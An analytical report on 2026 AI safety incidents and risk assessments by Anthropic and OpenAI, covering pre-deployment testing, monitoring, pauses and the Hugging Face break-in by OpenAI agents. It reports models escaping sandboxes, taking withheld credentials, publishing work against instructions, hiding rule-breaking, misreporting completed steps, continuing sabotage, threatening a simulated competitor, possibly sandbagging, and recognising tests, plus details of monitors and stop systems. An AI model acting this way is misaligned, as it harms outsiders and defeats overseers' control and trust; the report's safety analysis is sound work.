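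In its September announcement about Astra, OpenAI named two pathways to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised action. It said the second applies to both internal development and external deployment, which is why it monitors Astra's work for customers much as it does internally. Misalignment is a larger share of the risk when only the developer uses a model, but it remains a risk after release.

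Some of the harm from developer-only use is immediate. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing and involved no later model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. These models were doing test exercises rather than practical work for staff, but the people whose systems they entered had no chance to agree to the risk.

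Keeping a model inside the developer does make long-term misalignment a larger share of the risk, because the public can no longer misuse the model but sabotage through later models remains possible. Planning only for long-term sabotage would still be a mistake, because staff can misuse the model, and one with strong hacking ability can harm outsiders on the same day that something goes wrong.

### How misalignment could spread during use

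Developers usually test a model's behaviour before giving it to staff, then use the results to estimate how it will behave at work. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that these tests may miss the most likely way for a model to become consistently hostile in the near future. A model could start with largely harmless motives and pick up harmful ones while working.

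In an unusual case, one copy of the model might adopt a harmful goal when given an especially ambitious task and more access than it ever had in testing. The goal could then spread to other copies through shared code, stored notes or text on the internet. A more capable model might also change the instructions that other copies receive. An ambitious goal is more likely to spread than a passing error, because having more copies work on it would help achieve it.

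Redwood Research gives the example of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The case shows that odd behaviour can spread through public text without the model plotting anything, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could spread a secret long-term goal among copies doing technical work.

This kind of spread may require less skill than fooling the developer throughout training and testing. The harmful goal might not exist yet when the testers look for it, in which case good results before deployment would be accurate but soon out of date.

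In its April update, Anthropic considered whether a harmful plan could spread among copies of Mythos Preview. It argued that the copies could communicate mostly through text that employees or automated monitors would see, so somebody would probably notice if a plan reached hundreds of copies over a few days. Anthropic also doubted that the model could plan carefully enough to avoid being noticed.

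The attempt-and-success formula shows why both sides have a point. Suppose one harmful session influences 200 others, making 201 attempts. If 10% succeed, there will be about 20 serious incidents, compared with the original estimate of 0.1 a year. But if safeguards stop each attempt independently 90% of the time, they will almost certainly stop at least one, and staff could then intervene before the rest succeed. This protection fails if the same flaw in the safeguards lets every attempt through, or if the sessions act before anyone can respond.

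Redwood Research largely agrees that Mythos Preview lacked the necessary skill, but it expects later models to acquire it soon. It criticises Anthropic for discussing spread in one section but leaving it out of the overall assessment, which treats the model's motives at the start of deployment as a guide to its motives throughout. It still thinks Anthropic covered the problem better than Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, whose reports on particular models had not discussed it.

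It proposed that Anthropic add a separate pathway for spread and assess whether a model's motives stay stable during use. Anthropic's August report still had eight pathways, none specifically about spread. The omission matters most for models used only inside a company, where many copies may share code, notes and tools for months. Even a good test is not enough under those conditions if it is run only once, at the start.

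### Anthropic's August report and Model 2

Anthropic's August report, published on 14 August 2026, covers its models as of 15 July. Model 2, the one intended for internal use only, was the more capable of its two unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that Anthropic was not slowing its AI development in general.

Model 2 was slightly better than Mythos 5 overall, and its lead was larger on CoBench, which tests how well models diagnose problems that came up in Anthropic's own work. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 was therefore most useful for the kind of work that gives a misaligned model a chance to influence its successors. Keeping it inside Anthropic stopped outsiders from misusing it but did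 not reduce this risk.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change therefore reflects weaker confidence in the evidence and does not show that Anthropic measured more attempts at serious harm. The ratings have no strict definitions, and Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium".

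Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being noticed. The lack of evidence for a hidden harmful goal is reassuring only if this claim is true, and Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if it were false.

For most kinds of reversible harm from internal use, Anthropic's argument has four steps. A misaligned model would probably have to try more than once. Some of those attempts would probably happen where Anthropic was monitoring. The monitors would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic would then probably prevent the harm. Each step is plausible, but if each had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, there would be only about a 66% chance that all four held.

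Recent events cast doubt on the third step. Anthropic learned of the four break-ins only when it searched old records, and it didn't find one from January 2026 until August. Mowshowitz asks why a company that missed these should be confident it would notice something worse. The break-ins happened during tests, so they are not direct evidence of how well Anthropic monitors its staff's use of models. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its leading models as agents, which should help.

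Anthropic is less confident about stopping a model that is pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. It considers such a model very unlikely, but thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could prevent catastrophic harm from one. Mowshowitz thinks even this is too optimistic, because the company has probably not fixed a problem it hasn't detected. The overall rating therefore depends heavily on the model not being misaligned in this way.

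Outside reviewers broadly accepted the conclusion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Because the reviewers did not examine the underlying evidence, their agreement is mainly a check on Anthropic's reasoning.

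METR had much more access for a second review, which covered AI's effect on the speed of AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of automation. Faster research would bring the next model sooner, leaving the developer less time to find any sabotage before that model starts work.

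## Testing a model before staff may use it

AI developers used to do most of their safety testing just before a model's public release. This made sense when misuse by customers was the main worry. But a misaligned agent can damage its developer's own systems the first day staff use it, and a model that stays inside the company may never go through release testing. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as it looked ready in tests during training. Early versions could then work as coding agents inside the company, sometimes without a person approving each action. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added a separate check before giving it this kind of access.

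### Anthropic's 24-hour review

For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of internal tools that would let it work as an agent, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. Only a small testing group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen assessments at the same time. They placed the model in simulated situations that might tempt it to misbehave, gave it a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, and checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

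The team combined its findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. The review could therefore delay or prevent staff use of the model as an agent. It did not determine whether outsiders would get the model.

The team found no evidence that the model had a consistent harmful goal. The model refused to help steal weights or keys, even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about malicious instructions it had received. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a side task unnoticed when testers asked it to. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, such as by claiming to have completed steps it had skipped or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team recommended letting staff use the model, and they began using it on 24 February 2026.

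Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested the model enough on long tasks with real tools, the kind of use that worried the company most. The automated tester had trouble simulating very long sessions, and a small group could not reproduce the variety of work across the company. The short deadline also encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

Rare behaviour is hard to find in a day, however good the testers are. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of every 10,000. A team that examines 2,000 sessions has about an 82% chance of missing it. The team would need to examine about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company whose staff run a million sessions should expect about 100 cases.

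### What happened once staff used the model

The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one, an employee asked for help preparing some code, and the model posted it on a public website against the employee's wishes. In another, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In several cases the model obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

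In another incident, a simulated user in a behavioural test told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then published details of its exploit on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. It did not reach its own weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems.

In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, early versions of the model seemed to recognise that they had broken a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its assigned tasks and had no separate hidden goal. This makes a long-term plot less likely, but the model could still harm people by deleting or publishing their work.

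Anthropic responded by adding training exercises that penalised such behaviour. It has not seen the final version do anything as severe, although staff reported that the model still sometimes kept going when it should have stopped to ask for help. The company advised its outside partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse damage. It also admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff.

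Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that testing before use is still necessary but can't be the main way to control a model. They want developers to put more effort into widening access in stages, monitoring models in use, handling incidents and regularly renewing a model's permissions. The incidents support their argument. Still, testing takes only a day and could catch an openly hostile model before it reaches the company's systems, so Anthropic's decision to repeat the review for future models is sensible.

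### Why the best-behaved model could also be the riskiest

Mythos Preview could be both Anthropic's best-aligned model and its riskiest, because risk depends on how much harm each bad action does as well as how often the model takes one.

Suppose an older model acts recklessly in ten sessions per million and causes $1,000 of damage each time, or $10,000 over a million sessions. A newer model acts recklessly in only four sessions per million, but it is more skilled and has wider access, so it causes $10,000 of damage each time, or $40,000 over a million sessions. The newer model does four times as much damage even though it acts recklessly less often. If staff also use it twice as much, the damage doubles to $80,000.

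In Anthropic's tests, deceptive behaviour was less than half as common in Mythos Preview as in Opus 4.6. But when Mythos Preview misbehaved, its hacking skill let it do more damage. Its methods were also harder for an ordinary user to follow, which made casual supervision less effective.

Anthropic compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili think the comparison is misleading, because clients choose to go climbing, while people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane. This is a reasonable objection to the suggestion that everyone has accepted the risk, but the added danger can still outweigh the added care.

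### What behavioural tests can show

Anthropic relied first on behavioural tests to judge whether Mythos Preview would attempt any of the six kinds of harm in the company's April risk update. In the main automated audit, one AI model plays users and controls a simulated situation, while another scores the tested model's behaviour. Anthropic ran about 2,300 of these investigations, based on some 1,150 scenarios. Some investigations gave the model real tools on isolated computers, along with copies of Anthropic's own code.

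These tests can cover situations that would be rare or too dangerous to try for real, and researchers can repeat them on each new version. But the results depend on the situations the testers think of. Andon Labs, an outside company, had an early version run a simulated vending machine business with instructions to make more profit than its rivals. The model turned a competitor into a customer that depended on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Earlier Claude models had not done this in the same simulation.

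The results of sabotage tests also depend on how the situation begins. The British institute UK AISI found that Mythos Preview did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research. Testers also gave the model records of work in which sabotage had already begun. According to Anthropic's system card, an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. A model that doesn't start sabotage may therefore still continue it. However, these figures don't measure how often Mythos Preview would sabotage real research, because something would first have to start the sabotage.

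Anthropic has also tested its audits by training models to be misaligned and checking whether the audits catch them. It reports that the audits succeeded in the first three exercises but failed in the fourth. The model in the fourth exercise put flaws into code only after it had worked with the same memory file over several sessions, and the audit never created those conditions. Anthropic's monitoring, a separate safeguard, did detect the harmful behaviour.

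In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz takes this result as confirmation that a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations with a fairly simple strategy, if it settled on that strategy during training without anyone noticing. He is still confident that Anthropic was right about the alignment of Mythos Preview. The exercise shows that an audit can miss a dangerous model, but it doesn't measure how likely ordinary training is to produce one.

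### Training records and the model's internal workings

Training produces far more examples of a model's behaviour than any test suite. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to summarise several hundred thousand records from the training of Mythos Preview, and researchers read the summaries and some of the records. In about 0.01% of training episodes, Mythos Preview reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed and downloaded data that made its task easier. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal unrelated to its tasks.

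Such records can reveal bad habits early, but not how they will carry over to other work. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour during training and still did not foresee the incidents among its staff. A technical error also made some of the evidence less trustworthy. In about 8% of training episodes, the software that scored the model had access to its written reasoning. This may have taught the model to write reasoning that would earn a good score, whether or not it revealed what the model would do. Anthropic does not know how much effect the error had.

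Interpretability provides evidence that does not depend on the model describing itself honestly. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to particular ideas. In some of the incidents with early versions, they found patterns associated with rule-breaking and concealment, even where the written reasoning gave no clear sign of either. This suggests that the model recognized, at least to some degree, that its actions were forbidden.

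These patterns are hard to interpret, though. When researchers strengthened a pattern associated with unsafe code, the model became more likely to refuse the task at some strengths. The pattern seemed to represent both the forbidden action and the idea that it was wrong. Finding such a pattern therefore doesn't prove the model is about to misbehave. Researchers could also miss a dangerous motive because they don't know which pattern to look for.

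### Earlier models and pilot use

Anthropic also considered its earlier models. None of those in wide use had shown signs of a dangerous, consistent goal, and Anthropic believed they were too poor at keeping secrets to have hidden one. Since it trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, it had some reason to expect similar motives. But it gave this argument less weight than before because the unusually large increase in ability made the earlier models a less reliable guide to the new one.

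Pilot use by staff provides the most direct evidence about ordinary work, because the tasks and tools are real. It revealed the incidents that the 24-hour review had missed. However, staff do not usually create extreme situations, and their experience may not apply once the company gives the model new tools.

Pilot use also produces evidence only after staff have started using the model, so it cannot justify their initial access. A developer can reduce this problem by starting with a few users and limited permissions, then giving the model more access as evidence accumulates. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, restricting its use for a period before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent, according to the model's system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists, among the company's new precautions, alignment tests that could block internal use.

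### OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model in a similar position would attack systems outside its assignment. It chose some of the hardest problems and planted a second copy of the hidden flag in the infrastructure around the test. A well-aligned model should leave that infrastructure alone, even if it repeatedly fails to solve the assigned problem.

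OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the off-limits targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, so it usually failed rather than take the forbidden shortcut. OpenAI says it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training but did not build training exercises specifically for this test. Astra's result is therefore some evidence that it had learned a general habit of staying within its assignment.

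OpenAI tested Sol on unusually hard problems, some perhaps impossible, and removed safeguards that customers' versions have, so the figure does not mean that Sol attacks the wrong system in more than half of its ordinary work. Astra's zero also comes from one narrow setting, with only two planted targets. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, questions whether the test shows that Astra is better aligned, since the model might behave well only because it suspects a test.

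In another test, the British institute simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra went beyond the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases by trying to get malicious code into simulated open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but a developer can't assume that Astra will always infer an unstated boundary. The result might overstate the danger, because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute did not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

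OpenAI also tried to estimate how Astra would behave when OpenAI's staff used it for their work. It took 54,218 tasks that staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had Astra and Sol each carry out the next part of every task with simulated tools. A monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. "Serious" meant that a reasonable user would probably not have expected the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one case, Astra set up an automated helper with much broader permissions than the job needed, without asking first.

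These results show an improvement in work much closer to what staff do. Zero on the ExploitGym test is not enough to justify giving Astra unrestricted access, because at the rate in the simulation, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious cases.

### Models that recognise tests

The main weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise them and behave better than it would at work, in which case the results give little evidence of its normal behaviour. Because a model may suspect a test without writing that down, Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs of such suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite.

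The figure depends on whether Anthropic counts conversations or individual turns, since one turn can be enough for a whole conversation to count. During tests, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in only 7.6% of the model's turns, with another 9.4% unclear. In a sample of real work by staff, it found signs in about 0.3% of turns. Such signs were therefore about 25 times as common in tests as in real work, although the sample contained little high-stakes work.

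The model was especially likely to recognise a test when the scenario involved shutting it down, giving it great autonomy in high-stakes work, or letting it discover wrongdoing, which is where developers most need realistic results. If recognition had been random, the 29% rate would not matter much, because the other 71% would still show how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in the scenarios where recognition was common and in others, which is somewhat reassuring.

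A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would outside one. To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic weakened the internal patterns associated with it in an early version of Mythos Preview. The model became more willing to help users with harmful requests, but deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Even with these patterns weakened, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally. This is useful evidence that the model was not widely pretending to be well behaved, but Anthropic did not use the method in its most realistic tests and has not shown that it would reliably expose a model that was pretending.

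Later results suggest that the problem is growing. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that the model's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. At the next setting down, it did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo's tests lasted only three days, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in them were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

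In OpenAI's simulation of staff work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognizing the test in 9.6% of runs, and Sol's did in 2.8%. OpenAI therefore also compared the models only on tasks where neither showed such signs. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result makes it less likely that test recognition visible in Astra's reasoning explains the improvement, but it cannot rule out that Astra recognized tests without writing it down.

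### The case for and against relying on these assessments

Some critics think developers conclude far too much from such tests. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that do sloppy work and oversell the results. It draws mainly on experience with Anthropic's models. The author acknowledges that these problems are probably more common and more visible on very difficult or hard-to-check tasks. But developers want their strongest models for these tasks, so good behaviour on short tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to how a model will behave when doing safety research. Redwood had separately warned that a model's motives could change during use, after testing.

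Another LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, criticises both Anthropic and OpenAI for making general claims about alignment from measurements of everyday tasks. A lower rate of ordinary misbehaviour benefits staff, but it might reveal little about rare attempts at serious sabotage. Transformer reports that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. This is only one employee's suspicion, but OpenAI's own tests suggest that the company would probably miss such behaviour.

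Anthropic argues by elimination that it can rely on its April assessment. It had found no evidence that Mythos Preview had a dangerous hidden goal. If the model did have one, either it must have concealed the goal or the tests and pilot use failed to bring it out.

Anthropic thought concealment was unlikely because the model was not good enough at it. In one set of tests, the model had to complete a secret side task while writing out long reasoning, and it escaped detection only about 3.8% of the time. It also could not reliably keep a password secret over a long conversation. Anthropic considered it possible, though unlikely, that the model had done badly in these tests on purpose. To reduce the chance of having missed a problem, the company relied on pilot use, which probably included opportunities for all six kinds of harm.

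From this, Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of them, though it had been more confident about earlier models. The conclusion is reasonable for Mythos Preview because it rests on several kinds of evidence that do not all fail in the same way. However, the argument about concealment will not hold for later models. Earlier models had almost never escaped detection in the same kind of test, and OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning significantly better than Sol.

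Anthropic thought the main remaining chance of a missed problem came from changes in how staff used the model, such as heavy use of a new tool. A single review before staff start using the model cannot cover such changes. A developer should therefore test a model again before giving it significantly different work or wider permissions, even if the model has not changed.

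## When internal use goes wrong: incidents, pauses and restarts

Some problems appear only once a model is in use, however carefully the developer tested it. The developer then has to notice the problem, stop the model and decide what must change before work resumes. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported such cases in the second half of 2026. No one had asked the model to harm an outsider in any of these cases.

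### OpenAI's long-running research model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains that the model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions.

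In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significantly better method. It was told to post the results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's own instructions, which asked for public entries on GitHub. The test environment should have prevented this. Earlier models had given up, but this one kept trying for an hour until it succeeded.

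The main harm was to OpenAI, which lost control of its unpublished research. It closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other AI systems had submitted privately.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed these problems, but it noticed them because it was monitoring a small deployment. It paused internal use of the model and changed how it supervised long tasks. Its checks had judged one action at a time, but a series of acceptable-looking actions can add up to something nobody would approve. A new monitor checks the whole session and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer and turned the incidents into new tests.

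Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity, though some are still concerning. In one case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to shut down, but the command timed out.

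OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before its July post, and by the time of the post it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. No law required the pause, as Transformer points out, and it slowed OpenAI's research. One employee thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a popular system despite the slowdown.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed a much more serious case, in which its models broke into Hugging Face while attempting the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off many of their safeguards. According to OpenAI (2026), these included the ones it had just developed for long-running models.

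Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they set up a shared message board and began looking for answers outside the test. The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info* reports that METR and Redwood Research counted more than 1,000 agents on the board and more than 700 in the attack. Most agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring program would require more, so the attack did not raise their scores.

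According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords, other credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used accounts at four other services and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI saw several warning signs before it stopped the agents:

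| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared system | Rebuilt the system and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
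| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to act. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company later admitted it could have responded sooner. The people who handled the July outage didn't realise the message board was significant, although another team had seen an agent using it about six weeks before the break-in.

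The delay may also have made the prototype worse. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Training had rewarded some of this probing. A developer that lets such a run continue can therefore reinforce behaviour it should be removing.

The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because that was outside its task, but did so after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Others refused to take part. On 19 July, a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left to regain control of part of OpenAI's research systems. These events resemble the spread of misalignment during use that Redwood Research worries about, although these agents shared the narrow aim of solving test problems and there is no evidence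 of a lasting hostile goal.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test throughout the company and cut research systems off from outside networks. Stopping the model took longer. By 23 July, staff believed they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. OpenAI encrypted the prototype and removed researchers' access to it.

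Other work resumed one job at a time, with monitoring, review, and restrictions on each job's environment and network access. Even lower-risk hacking tests did not restart automatically. OpenAI also made pausing the default response to the most serious alerts, which it had not been on 27 June. If the safety, security and research staff on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

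When OpenAI later replayed the July activity with its new monitoring, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left the test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result is encouraging but may not carry over to a different incident, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this one. An alert would also have achieved little if staff had responded as they did in June.

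OpenAI's testers in July were using less-protected versions of the models than its customers were. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, models could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. The July tests also lacked the monitors that covered most of the staff's coding work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thinks OpenAI treats the problem as more ordinary than it is. He also complains that the company's report includes almost none of its employees' reasoning. This omission is significant because outsiders know that staff advised against stopping the test on 27 June but don't know why.

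### Claude's access to outside systems and websites

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* gives the number of companies as three, and Anthropic later found a fourth. It discovered all four only in old records, when there was nothing left to stop, so the useful response was to extend its monitoring.

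Other companies' tests went wrong in similar ways. Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reproduces a news story about a model Meta was developing that hacked an outside system after an independent testing company made a set-up error. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, a headline attributes such errors in incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to Irregular, the company that later tested Astra. If several developers hire the same tester, one mistake can affect all of them. Developers should therefore monitor the tests that contractors run for them and be able to stop those too.

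On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described a wider set of cases in which Claude, during evaluations and ordinary internal work, took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police case suggests that even a model without exceptional hacking skill can cause trouble if a test connects it to real services.

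### OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached the internet during training, which it was not supposed to be able to do, and contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the agents had been on the internet for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

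OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Work resumed on 1 October without live internet access. The company stopped more work than it had in July, although this incident was much smaller. The pause was expensive, and the Greek technology site InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused without knowing whether its competitors had comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

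In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs, which Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission before producing more output. The model can continue producing output for up to 35 seconds after a stop order, because the software stores permissions briefly to handle the number of requests. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, models also stop producing output if the stopping system itself fails.

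A central system could have helped in July, when staff were still finding versions of the prototype nine days after they began shutting it down. Such a system works only on jobs connected to it, so OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside it.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding a problem. If staff then take the full 30 minutes to decide and the stop order takes 35 seconds, the whole response takes just over an hour. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours, so an hour would probably be fast enough to interrupt a similar attack. An hour would have been too slow to keep the contest entry private, since others could copy the method as soon as the model posted it. Developers need to block irreversible actions like this in advance.

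### Did OpenAI slow Astra's development soon enough?

OpenAI restricted work with Astra in August because of the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's own test results. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking, and it stopped any internal work with Astra that fell below a new security standard. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and expand its monitoring.

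OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while it ran smaller ones to collect evidence about the models' behaviour and test the new safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra also had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, though the figure varies a good deal between jobs. This extra computing gives a developer a reason to monitor only the work that seems most dangerous. OpenAI was doing that before July, and the tests that caused the break-in were among the work it left unmonitored.

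OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new security and safety requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. Four days later, it formally rated Astra Critical.

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards for a Critical model during development, and to halt until it has specified them. Whether OpenAI met this rule depends on when it began to apply. If that was 1 September, OpenAI has a good case that it complied, because it had already introduced stricter controls and judged them sufficient. The case is weaker if the rule applied from 7 August, because OpenAI stopped only some of the work then. Astra jobs that met the new standard could continue, and the company had not finished rewriting the framework.

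The rule requires a halt once a model has reached the threshold, and in early August OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI therefore probably kept to the letter of its rule and took some precautions before it had to. But a rule like this rewards a developer for being slow to conclude that a model has reached the threshold. It would be safer to require a halt as soon as the developer can no longer rule out that a model is Critical, and to let work resume only if it meets a published standard.

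Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the pause might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Critics thought OpenAI had acted too late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, stresses that OpenAI saw models leaving their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. Mowshowitz had similarly complained in the title of an earlier post that OpenAI trained its models for months while they coordinated exploits.

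Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, credited OpenAI with improving its security but said the company's own report was the best argument against self-monitoring. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

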